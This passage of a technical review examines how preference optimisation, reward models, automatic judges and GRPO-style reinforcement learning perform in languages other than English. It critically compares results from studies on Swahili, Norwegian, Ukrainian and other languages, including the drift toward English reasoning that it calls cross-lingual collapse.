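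After English-only instruction tuning, more than half of the replies to Finnish prompts were not in Finnish. Adding about 440 Finnish examples raised the share of replies in Finnish to 90%. DPO then improved how well the model followed instructions but did not change the language of its replies, as one would expect when both answers in every preference pair are in the same language.

Some developers may have only a handful of preference pairs in their target language. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) address this by training a model on other languages so that it becomes easy to adapt. In each round, the method takes one trial training step in a language, checks the result on fresh pairs in that language, and adjusts the starting point so that the trial step would have worked better. With 100 pairs in the target language, this improved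 win rates by up to 33.4% over ordinary methods. Their examples of low-resource languages include Romanian, which Lai and colleagues classed as medium-resource.

### Preferring the right language

Preference pairs can also teach a model directly which language to answer in. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, machine-translated 6,400 English prompts and their answers into a target language, such as Swahili. In each preference pair, the preferred answer is in the language of the prompt and the rejected answer is in the other language. Because one answer is a translation of the other, they should in principle differ only in language.

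Since they started from base models that did not yet answer questions reliably, they combined this with ordinary instruction tuning on the target language:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\lambda)\left(L_{\text{en}} + L_{\text{target}}\right)$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual loss for imitating the target-language answers. $L_{\text{en}}$ and $L_{\text{target}}$ are DPO losses on the English and target-language prompts, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Most experiments trained only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words.

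For a Swahili prompt, this approach always labels the machine-translated Swahili answer as preferred, which is the opposite of how Dang and colleagues' method treats translated text. The model may well learn translationese along with Swahili as a result, but a developer without a model that writes good Swahili may have no better option.

Lee and colleagues compared the result with supervised tuning on the same English and translated data, using five base models and six languages. Two of the six, Swahili and Yoruba, were low-resource, based on the amount of text in Llama 2's pretraining data. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers, partly on whether they were in the right language. The reading comprehension score is accuracy on Belebele, where guessing would score 25%.

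| Base model | Swahili: win rate | Swahili: reading, supervised → new method | Yoruba: win rate | Yoruba: reading, supervised → new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 23.9% → 28.6% | 67.1% | 26.0% → 29.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 26.6% → 32.3% | 67.3% | 25.1% → 27.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.0% | 42.0% → 42.6% | 64.0% | 29.6% → 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.3% | 34.3% → 38.8% | 51.1% | 31.7% → 31.9% |
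| Qwen 2.5 3B | 74.7% | 36.6% → 39.8% | 68.9% | 27.0% → 29.6% |

Larger gains in the judge's comparisons did not mean larger gains on the reading test. Llama 3 won 83.0% of Swahili comparisons, yet its reading score rose by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Mistral's reading score rose by 4.5 points, but the judge rated its answers hardly any differently. The most likely explanation for Llama 3's results is that it already understood a fair amount of Swahili and the new method made it answer in Swahili more often. In Yoruba, every model scored close to chance on the reading test, however much the judge preferred its answers.

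The method also prevented a drop in English performance. On a translated version of MMLU that requires written answers, Llama 3 scored 49.1% in English after supervised tuning on English alone, 44.5% after supervised tuning on English and Swahili, and 55.8% with the new method. In Swahili, it scored 27.6% after supervised tuning on both languages and 33.4% with the new method.

Lee and colleagues compared Llama 2 models in which they trained only the attention layers with versions in which they trained every parameter. The two performed about equally in Chinese and Korean, but in Swahili the attention-only model won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 69.6%. Small changes were apparently enough to bring out the Chinese and Korean abilities the model already had, while Swahili needed changes to more of the network.

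## Reward models and automatic judges outside English

In most of the preference experiments, including the one on Maltese, one model scored answers for training and another graded the results. If neither model's scores distinguish good Maltese from bad, training can raise the trained model's win rate while making its Maltese worse.

If the reward model and the automatic judge share a bias, such as one towards long lists, it can go unnoticed. Using different models for the two roles helps only if their biases differ, and most such models learned human preferences mainly from English data.

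### Accuracy by language

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 reward models in 22 languages other than English. It used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The table shows four of the models in eight of the languages. The last column averages the published scores of all 23 models.

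| Language | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemma 2 9B | URM Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 2.5 13B RM | All 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 83.9% | 77.8% | 79.4% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| Spanish | 84.7% | 77.6% | 79.8% | 74.8% | 70.4% |
| Indonesian | 83.9% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Arabic | 83.7% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 61.9% | 66.1% |
| Greek | 82.7% | 76.3% | 73.3% | 57.1% | 65.0% |
| Hindi | 83.2% | 76.8% | 72.9% | 56.3% | 64.7% |
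| Hebrew | 82.4% | 75.0% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 64.4% |
| Persian | 81.9% | 75.5% | 74.2% | 57.7% | 64.1% |

(The paper's text names Arabic as the lowest language, at 62.8%, which does not match its own scores for individual models.)

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma 2 are general-purpose models that the researchers asked to compare two answers. General-purpose models scored about 3% lower on average in the other languages than in English. The other two models in the table are dedicated reward models, a type that scored more than 8% lower. In Hindi, the Tülu reward model was barely better than chance. Dedicated reward models often supply the training signal, while general-purpose models usually judge the results, so outside English the training signal may be less reliable than the evaluation.

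The losses also varied by task. On ordinary chat, the Llama-based reward model scored 20.8 points lower than in English, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.6 points lower. On reasoning, where one answer is usually incorrect, the ten best models lost only 2.3 points on average.

These results don't cover any low-resource languages, since Gureja and colleagues rate every language they tested as high- or mid-resource. Accuracy probably falls further in Swahili or Yoruba, but we can't tell from these results by how much. Even among the languages tested, the amount of data does not fully explain the ranking. Persian and Hindi are in a better-supported class than Indonesian on Joshi and colleagues' scale, yet the models did worse in both. The four languages with the lowest averages all use non-Latin scripts.

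The benchmark also barely measures how well a model judges the language itself. Both answers in a pair went through the same translator, and the label comes from the English originals. A model can therefore score well by recognising the more helpful answer, even if it cannot tell natural Hindi from stilted Hindi. Switching from a weaker translation program to Google Translate raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points, so translation errors probably account for some of the gap with English.

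One part of the benchmark uses human ratings of language quality, but it covers only translation between English and either German or Chinese. GPT-4o picked the better of two German translations 95% of the time when their ratings were far apart, and 61% when they were close. After preference optimisation, two answers from the same model may well differ as little as the close pairs did.

### Reward models from another language

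Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model trained on ratings in one language, such as English, could improve a model's answers in another, such as Spanish. They used the reward model either for reinforcement learning or for best-of-n, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They tested summaries of news and how-to articles in six languages (English, German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese) and open-ended dialogue in three.

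The method generally worked. For some language pairs, people preferred the new answers to the old ones more than 70% of the time. In the summarisation experiments with best-of-n, the borrowed reward models had an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 pairs of different languages, according to a judge model, compared with 57.5% for reward models trained on translated ratings.

A reward model trained in another language sometimes beat one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a Spanish reward model learns to give higher scores to particular Spanish words, which a Spanish model can then overuse, and that an English reward model creates fewer such shortcuts. Their evidence for this is slight. Counts of the words in a summary explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and summary were in the same language, and 63% when they were not.

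In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) likewise found that English reward models beat those trained in the target language, by 3% to 4% on average, on a multilingual version of RewardBench, the English test on which M-RewardBench is based. If that version also consists of translated English pairs with English labels, it favours reward models trained on English. A target-language reward model might be better at detecting flaws that such a test leaves out, like unnatural phrasing.

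Accuracy on labelled pairs also poorly predicts how useful a reward model will be in training. Wu and colleagues ranked source languages by how accurately their reward models judged summaries and by how much they improved the final model. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.1. The Vietnamese reward model was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common label, yet training with it still improved the summaries. A low M-RewardBench score for a language is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that training in that language will fail.

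### Agreement between judges and people

Wu and colleagues also compared their judge models with people who described themselves as native or advanced speakers. On Spanish summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 62% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 66%, while two people agreed with each other 67% of the time. In English, the figures were 69% for GPT-4, 65% for PaLM 2 and 63% for two people. The judge models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, though people often disagreed about which summary was better.

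But agreement rates don't distinguish random disagreement from bias. Random errors will mostly cancel out over several hundred comparisons, but if a judge consistently overrates long answers, more comparisons will only make the wrong result look more certain. The two judges might also have done much worse in a language with less data than Spanish, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only relatively high-resource languages.

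### Scoring a solution by its English counterpart

Some methods avoid human ratings in the target language by deriving preferences from English. She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, did this for maths. Their starting models had already learned to solve problems step by step in ten languages. For each problem, the model wrote a solution in English and several in another language, such as Swahili. A translation program then scored each Swahili solution by how closely it matched the English one:

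$$S(y) = P_{\text{MT}}(y_{\text{en}} \mid y)$$

Here $y$ is the Swahili solution, $y_{\text{en}}$ is the English solution, and $P_{\text{MT}}$ is the probability that the translation program assigns to the English text as a translation of the Swahili. The higher-scoring of any two Swahili solutions became the preferred answer for DPO. She and colleagues repeated the process three times, with new solutions each time.

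In one problem, 182 students want mashed potatoes, and 166 more students than that want bacon. The English solution adds the numbers and gets 348, but one Chinese solution subtracts them and gets 16. This Chinese solution scored worse than one that adds, because the English text is an unlikely translation of it.

This signal rewards resemblance to English, and nothing in it checks whether the English solution is right. If the English solution subtracts by mistake, a Swahili solution that makes the same mistake will win. The final answers provide an independent test, however. The table shows accuracy before and after on two sets of school maths problems, for models built on Llama 2 and on Mistral:

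| Language | Llama 2 7B, MSVAMP | Llama 2 7B, MGSM | Mistral 7B, MSVAMP | Mistral 7B, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 27.7% → 48.8% | 29.2% → 30.8% | 47.0% → 62.9% | 44.0% → 55.2% |
| Swahili | 39.4% → 56.0% | 36.4% → 37.6% | 54.4% → 71.4% | 50.4% → 61.6% |
| Thai | 35.9% → 55.2% | 33.6% → 38.0% | 52.6% → 71.3% | 54.4% → 60.4% |
| English | 46.4% → 58.4% | 52.0% → 45.6% | 74.4% → 81.1% | 76.0% → 82.0% |

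The models clearly solved more problems in Bengali and Swahili, and this result does not depend on a judge's preferences. The Llama 2 results on MGSM are less encouraging. The gap between English and Swahili shrank from 15.6 points to 8.0, but mostly because English fell by 6.4 points, while Swahili rose by only 1.2.

It is less clear that agreement with English caused the gains. The Llama 2 model's English accuracy on MSVAMP rose by 12 points, although the preference data contained no English. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on a new set of arithmetic problems. She and colleagues also tried supervised tuning on the model's own correct solutions to those problems. For the Llama 2 model, this raised average accuracy on MSVAMP from 41.2% to 48.7%, but lowered it on MGSM from 39.5% to 34.4%. Their method reached 57.4% on MSVAMP and 41.6% on MGSM.

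That comparison varied both the signal and the training method, and Zhang and colleagues found that supervised tuning can do worse than DPO even on a model's own best answers. To isolate the signal's effect, one could run DPO twice on the same solutions, choosing the preferred ones by their agreement with English in one run and by whether their final answers are correct in the other.

Correct answers also don't show whether the solutions are written in good Swahili. This method could encourage translationese, because a solution that follows English wording closely may be easier to match with the English text. Swahili speakers would have to read the solutions to check.

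### Reusing an English-tuned model's probabilities

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, needed neither a separate reward model nor a translation score. They relied on the result behind DPO, that a tuned model's probabilities imply a reward. If English preference training made an answer more likely than it was before, that answer presumably has qualities that the training favoured. To score a Bengali answer, they put it after the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in Bengali:

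$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha\,|y|$$

$x$ is the Bengali prompt, $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version with the added instruction, and $y$ is the Bengali answer. $p_{\text{DPO}}$ is the probability under the model after English DPO, and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability under the instruction-tuned model it started from. $|y|$ is the answer's length, $\beta$ is the constant from DPO, and $\alpha$ sets the length penalty.

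Yang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through DPO in English only. For each of 3,000 prompts in each language, the model wrote ten answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. They trained on these pairs, had the improved model write new answers, and repeated the process. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's:

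| Language | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

Every language improved, but Swahili remained far behind. Its gap with English grew from 13.9 points to 25.8, although both win rates nearly doubled.

These win rates do not adjust for length. In the main experiment, on English, French, German, Russian and Spanish, answers were about a third longer after two rounds. The average win rate rose by 12.7 points without a length adjustment and by 6.0 points with one. If the same applies to Bengali and Swahili, a good part of their gains may just reflect longer answers.

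To test the signal, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs in each of the five main languages. It agreed with the ordering 71% of the time in English and 61–69% in the others. Agreement fell to 54–57% when the prompt was in the answer's own language, and to 46–48% when the 8B model first translated the answer into English. Translating an answer before scoring it can evidently destroy information needed for the score, at least when a model of that size translates it.

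They did not report this test for Bengali, Swahili or Thai, where the signal is most doubtful. The formula measures what English preference training favours, such as a thorough and well-organised reply. It is only as reliable as the model's probabilities in the answer's language, and a model that knows little Swahili may give a clumsy sentence about the same probability as a good one. Scores on translated tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly moved in the five main languages, so the gains there were in judged quality rather than competence. To check whether the same is true in Swahili, researchers could run Belebele before and after preference training and ask Swahili speakers to compare answers of similar length.

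### Learning from human corrections

Human translators often correct machine translations, and their corrections can serve as preferences. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) treated the corrected translation as the preferred answer and the raw machine output as the rejected one. This requires human work, but translators had already done it for other purposes. Of the signals that need no new ratings, this one reflects the target language most directly, because a person has fixed the grammar and wording.

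They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 such pairs in each of eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. None of these is low-resource by the usual thresholds. They also changed the DPO loss for each pair to

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)\right] + \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_w\mid x)}{\log p(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $p$ is the probability under the model being trained. This version drops the frozen reference model and adds a ratio weighted by $\alpha$. Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as a measure of confidence, which should grow when the model clearly favours the preferred answer. It should give less weight to ambiguous pairs and compensate for languages that need more tokens for the same sentence.

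As printed, however, the ratio has the opposite effect. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a more likely answer has a logarithm closer to zero. If the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the model ranks them correctly and the ratio is 0.8. If the values are swapped, the model ranks them incorrectly and the ratio rises to 1.25. The extra term therefore reduces the loss most on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. The method may still help, but the explanation for it doesn't match the formula.

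Pokharel and colleagues' main result is that the new loss beat DPO by at least 16% in how often the model gave the corrected translation a higher probability than the raw one. This shows that the model learned to rank such pairs, but not that it writes better. On open-ended questions, a GPT-4 Turbo judge rated the new model 7.40 out of 10 on average, the DPO model 7.09 and the original 7.03. But in German, the new model scored 7.07, below the original's 7.43.

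They also ran a multilingual version of IFEval, the test scored by a program that Zosa and colleagues used for Finnish. Under strict scoring, the new method got 29% in Japanese, compared with 23% for DPO, and was within two points of DPO in English, French and Spanish. But the corrections in the training data were about wording, so a closer test would be to have native speakers look for errors in new answers.

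### Ranking answers across languages

CRPO ranks answers in two languages together. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) translated English preference pairs with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat. For a Swahili prompt, the good Swahili answer ranks first, followed by the good English answer, the bad Swahili answer and the bad English answer. This ranking rewards replying in the right language, but the English data alone determine which answers count as good.

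The same gpt-5-chat then judged the results. The table shows win rates against a model with supervised tuning only, adjusted for length, so anything below 50% is a loss:

| Base model | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, CRPO | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |

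DPO on translated pairs produced worse answers than supervised tuning alone in all six cases. CRPO did better than DPO every time but beat supervised tuning in only three cases, one of them narrowly. In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, both methods beat supervised tuning with every base model. So the same preference training helped the better-supported languages and often harmed the others.

The study also retested the 2025 method of Lee, Hong and colleagues, which trains a model to prefer an answer in the prompt's language to a translation of that answer. In the original study, Llama 3 trained this way won 83.0% of Swahili comparisons against supervised tuning. In the retest it won 44.9%, apparently on the same translated prompts. With Llama 2 7B, the win rate fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The judge had changed from GPT-4o to gpt-5-chat, and the training data and settings also differed, so it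 is impossible to know which change reversed the result. The reversal suggests that a Swahili win rate from one judge and one training run is weak evidence.

gpt-5-chat both translated the training answers and judged the final ones, so its scores would probably not reflect any mistakes it habitually makes in Swahili. The Belebele results avoid this problem, and they show a smaller difference between the methods. In Swahili, Llama 3 scored 47.6% after DPO and 49.2% after CRPO, and Llama 2 scored 29.2% after both.

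The meta-learning method of Lin, Son and colleagues prepares a model to learn quickly from about 100 preference pairs in the target language. It makes better use of the labels but does not change which answers are labelled as preferred. The model could therefore learn fluent speakers' standards if they chose the preferred answers, but it would learn an English-centred judge's standards if that judge chose them.

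### A fluent model from a less fluent judge

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, asked native speakers about the language itself. They wanted to build an assistant that writes natural Norwegian without using any Norwegian instruction data. Their base model, NorMistral 11B, had been trained on a lot of Norwegian text. They tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations so that it would answer questions, then used reinforcement learning with machine-translated Norwegian prompts.

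For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers. Mistral Nemo 12B, a general-purpose model, graded them for qualities such as correctness and safety, using a human-written English answer as a guide. As in RLOO, each grade counted only relative to the grades of the other answers to the same prompt. The model therefore trained only on Norwegian answers it had written itself, rather than on translated ones.

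Samuel and colleagues compared the result with two alternatives. One was the same base model after supervised tuning on machine translations of the same English answers. The other was the official assistant version of Mistral Nemo, which stood for ordinary multilingual tuning. Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts, which took each of them 15 to 20 hours. The win rates below count ties as half a win:

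| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against translated tuning | 67.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Translated tuning against Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

The comparison with translated tuning is fairer because both models had the same base and prompts. About a third of the pairs in that comparison were equally fluent, and the rest differed mostly in occasional traces of translationese. Mistral Nemo lacked NorMistral's additional Norwegian training, so its poor performance reflects pretraining more than multilingual tuning.

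Mistral Nemo was also the judge during training, so the trained model wrote much better Norwegian than the model that graded it. To check that this was not due to chance, Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with other judges, for a total of eight. They measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which had matched the speakers' consensus in 85.5% of the cases where the speakers had a preference. The judges' fluency ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%, but every trained model scored between 92.1% and 94.2%. The correlation between the judges' fluency and the trained models' fluency was 0.067, which is close to zero.

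A likely reason is that the judge only had to choose among answers that were already fluent. If all eight are in good Norwegian, a judge that ignores style can pick the most helpful one without harming fluency. Exposure to translated answers did lower final fluency, which fell from 94.2% to 91.0% when Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 English conversations used at the start.

In this method, the model learned Norwegian during pretraining, and later training preserved its fluency. The judge's grades, guided by English answers, mostly affected content. The speakers rated only fluency, so their ratings don't show whether the answers were also more correct or useful.

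The approach also requires a fluent base model and a judge that understands the language, and many low-resource languages lack one or both. Norwegian has little instruction data but enough text to produce a fluent base model. Some of the judges wrote poor Norwegian, but all of them understood it well, answering between 86% and 92% of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test. A judge that barely understands a language could not reliably pick the most helpful answer, and a base model that writes the language badly would have no fluency to preserve.

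## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers in several languages

In the Norwegian experiment, a language model had to grade every answer. For a maths problem, a program can grade the answer by comparing it with a known solution. Developers now use reinforcement learning on such problems, alongside instruction tuning and preference optimisation, to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Researchers call this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because it rewards correct answers, a gain in Swahili is easier to interpret as improved ability than a higher win rate from a language model judge.

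The checker can still make mistakes, more often in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) compared a strict checker, which accepts only an exact match, with a more careful one. The strict checker rejected 64.2% of Qwen3 8B's correct Japanese answers, 12.2% of its correct English ones and 7.3% of its correct Chinese ones. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers had the right number inside angle brackets. Training can also raise a score by fixing the format of the answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report that reinforcement learning on Greek problems cut the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%. Some of any gain may also come from drawing out ability the model already had.

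### How GRPO compares attempts

Most of the multilingual experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. As in RLOO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward counts relative to the rest. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the group teaches the model nothing.

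Suppose a model makes four attempts at a Ukrainian problem, one in English and three in Ukrainian, and only the English one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{English}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{Ukrainian}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

The checker did not score the language, but the update makes English words more likely after a Ukrainian prompt and Ukrainian words less likely. One lucky English attempt has little effect, but the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so training favours English whenever English attempts are right more often than Ukrainian ones. The model then writes more English attempts, which gives the algorithm more of them to reward.

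### Cross-lingual collapse

In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned model, on school maths problems translated into Ukrainian. Its accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the Ukrainian share of the words in its reasoning fell to 0.3% from either 82.9% or 97.9% (the paper gives both figures). Most of this drop happened between training steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also jumped. Park and colleagues call this kind of language switch "cross-lingual collapse".

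They trained three small models separately in each of five languages. The table shows two of them, before and after training:

| Language | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Llama: reasoning in the language | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen: reasoning in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 62.1% → 63.4% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 56.0% → 62.6% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 35.6% → 43.1% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
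| Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 42.2% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

The third model, OLMo 2 1B, whose training was overwhelmingly English, collapsed in all five languages.

Park and colleagues conclude that collapse gets worse as a language's resources shrink, from Chinese and Japanese through Korean to Thai and Ukrainian. The table supports this only loosely. Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but still reasoned mostly in Thai when trained on Thai, while Qwen collapsed in Thai but not in Ukrainian. Llama's accuracy in Thai rose by 16.3 points, nearly as much as in Ukrainian, so a model could gain a lot without switching to English. None of the five languages is among those with the least data, and even Thai and Ukrainian have far more text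 than Swahili.

Training on harder problems can make a model reason much less in a language it had used consistently before. After 2,000 steps on Korean school problems, 94.0% of Qwen's reasoning on such problems was in Korean. When Park and colleagues added harder Korean problems to the training data, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of difficult maths problems, was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% without the harder problems. Supervised tuning on Korean solutions to the same harder mix kept the reasoning in Korean, but accuracy on MATH500 reached only 30.9%.

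### What a Ukrainian speaker gains

The Ukrainian training narrowed the gap between Llama's English and Ukrainian accuracy from about 26 points to 10 because Ukrainian prompts now led to the kind of reasoning the model already did well in English. Llama did not become much better at maths, as its accuracy on the English version of the school problems rose by only 0.6 points, to 80.8%.

Park and colleagues gave a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, each problem in both English and Chinese, before and after training on Chinese problems. After training, the share of problems it solved only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. Most of the improvement in Chinese therefore came from eliciting ability the model already showed in English. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in factual recall, where a model internally ranks the English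 form of an answer highly but fails to produce the Spanish or Chinese one.

In the collapsed examples the whole reply is in English, including the explanation. This helps a user who only needs the number, since the model is right 71% of the time instead of 54%. A pupil who needs the steps explained in Ukrainian is worse off, as is anyone who wants to check the reasoning and can't read English. As one remedy, Park and colleagues suggest letting the model reason internally and then give a brief explanation in the user's language.

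Keeping Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian lowered its accuracy. Llama reached 62.5% with a reward for the share of Ukrainian words, 62.1% with a fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian reasoning, and 63.8% when attempts mostly in English were discarded. These scores are well below the 70.9% it reached without these measures, but 8 to 10 points above its starting accuracy, so Llama kept roughly half of the gain when trained to reason in Ukrainian.

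Sampling less randomly during training sacrificed less accuracy. It reduced the number of English attempts that the algorithm could reward, and the model reached 65.6% accuracy with 81.2% of its reasoning in Ukrainian. Llama's improvement depended more on English for the harder MATH500 problems. With the same sampling change, accuracy on those problems rose only from 35.6% to 37.4%, compared with 47.6% for the collapsed model.

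### Reinforcement learning against instruction tuning

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, compared GRPO with instruction tuning, starting from the base model Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained it on maths problems in one language at a time and tested it on MGSM in ten languages. The table shows accuracy in five of them and the average over all ten:

| Test language | Base model | Instruction tuning, English | GRPO, English | GRPO, German |
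|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4% | 64.7% | 85.8% | 91.0% |
| German | 33.5% | 50.7% | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| Thai | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.0% | 75.3% |
| Bengali | 1.2% | 26.2% | 47.5% | 63.3% |
| Swahili | 7.3% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| Ten languages | 31.8% | 45.2% | 62.7% | 71.5% |

Reinforcement learning on English problems raised Qwen's accuracy by 46 points in Bengali but only 2 in Swahili, and the gap between English and Swahili grew from 56 points to 76. That run included no training in Bengali or Swahili, so the difference must come from the base model, which evidently had a good deal of ability in Bengali that it couldn't use at first, and very little in Swahili. With another base model, SmolLM3 3B, English training raised accuracy in Swahili from 4.0% to 16.5% and in Bengali from 5.7% to 22.2%, so which languages benefit also depends on the model.

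GRPO beat instruction tuning in every language on this test, but the algorithm may not be the main reason. Huang and colleagues also tried supervised tuning on correct answers sampled from the GRPO-trained model. With German training data, this averaged 66.8%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary instruction tuning and 71.5% for GRPO. The model therefore kept most of the advantage by imitating good answers in its own style. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that supervised tuning depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the algorithm's effect, because the answers came from a model already trained with GRPO.

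On a multilingual set of science questions, models scored 9.8% after English instruction tuning and 26.2% after English GRPO. The original English test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. GRPO therefore left models roughly at chance, and instruction tuning seems to have left them unable to give a usable answer, so these scores are weak evidence about scientific ability in any language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) provides better evidence from outside mathematics. It reports that GRPO also generalised across languages better than instruction tuning when models had to fill in software commands in the user's language.

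More surprisingly, German training data worked better than English, by 8.8 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that German grammar might encourage more flexible reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the German-trained model learned to stop reasoning in German. On MMath500, a multilingual set of harder problems, it answered none of the German questions in German, while the English-trained model answered 96.2% of them in German. Training on English prompts produces no German reasoning for the algorithm to replace. The scores fit this explanation, since the two models were level on the English questions (62.8% and 62.7%) but almost 10 points apart on the German ones. However, this explanation does not account for the German-trained model's better results on the English questions in MGSM.

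### Eleven training languages and nine models

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, ran by far the largest of these studies. They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three Qwen3 base models, the three post-trained Qwen3 models of the same sizes, two Gemma 3 models and SmolLM3. Each model had separate training runs in English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and one on all eleven together.

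The training problems came from *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a program that generates puzzles in arithmetic, logic, games and similar areas from templates in 14 languages. The program can vary a puzzle's difficulty, so each run could adjust it to how well the model was doing in that language. Dobler and colleagues trained on 62 kinds of puzzle and kept 30 others for testing. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for reasoning in a chosen language, which was English in one set of runs and the language of the prompt in another.

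The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged across all nine models, on new examples of the puzzles used in training. Training rewarded reasoning in English throughout.

| Training language | English | Spanish | Thai | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 27.5 | 24.2 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Thai | 22.7 | 22.9 | 28.6 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
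| Bengali | 21.9 | 21.9 | 23.4 | 30.7 | 23.1 | 19.9 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Training in any language improved results in every other language. Well-supported languages gained little extra from training on their own data. French, for example, did nearly as well after training in Spanish as after training in French. Swahili benefited much more from its own data, which raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points, compared with 20.5 for Telugu data, the next-best single language, and 17.3 for English.

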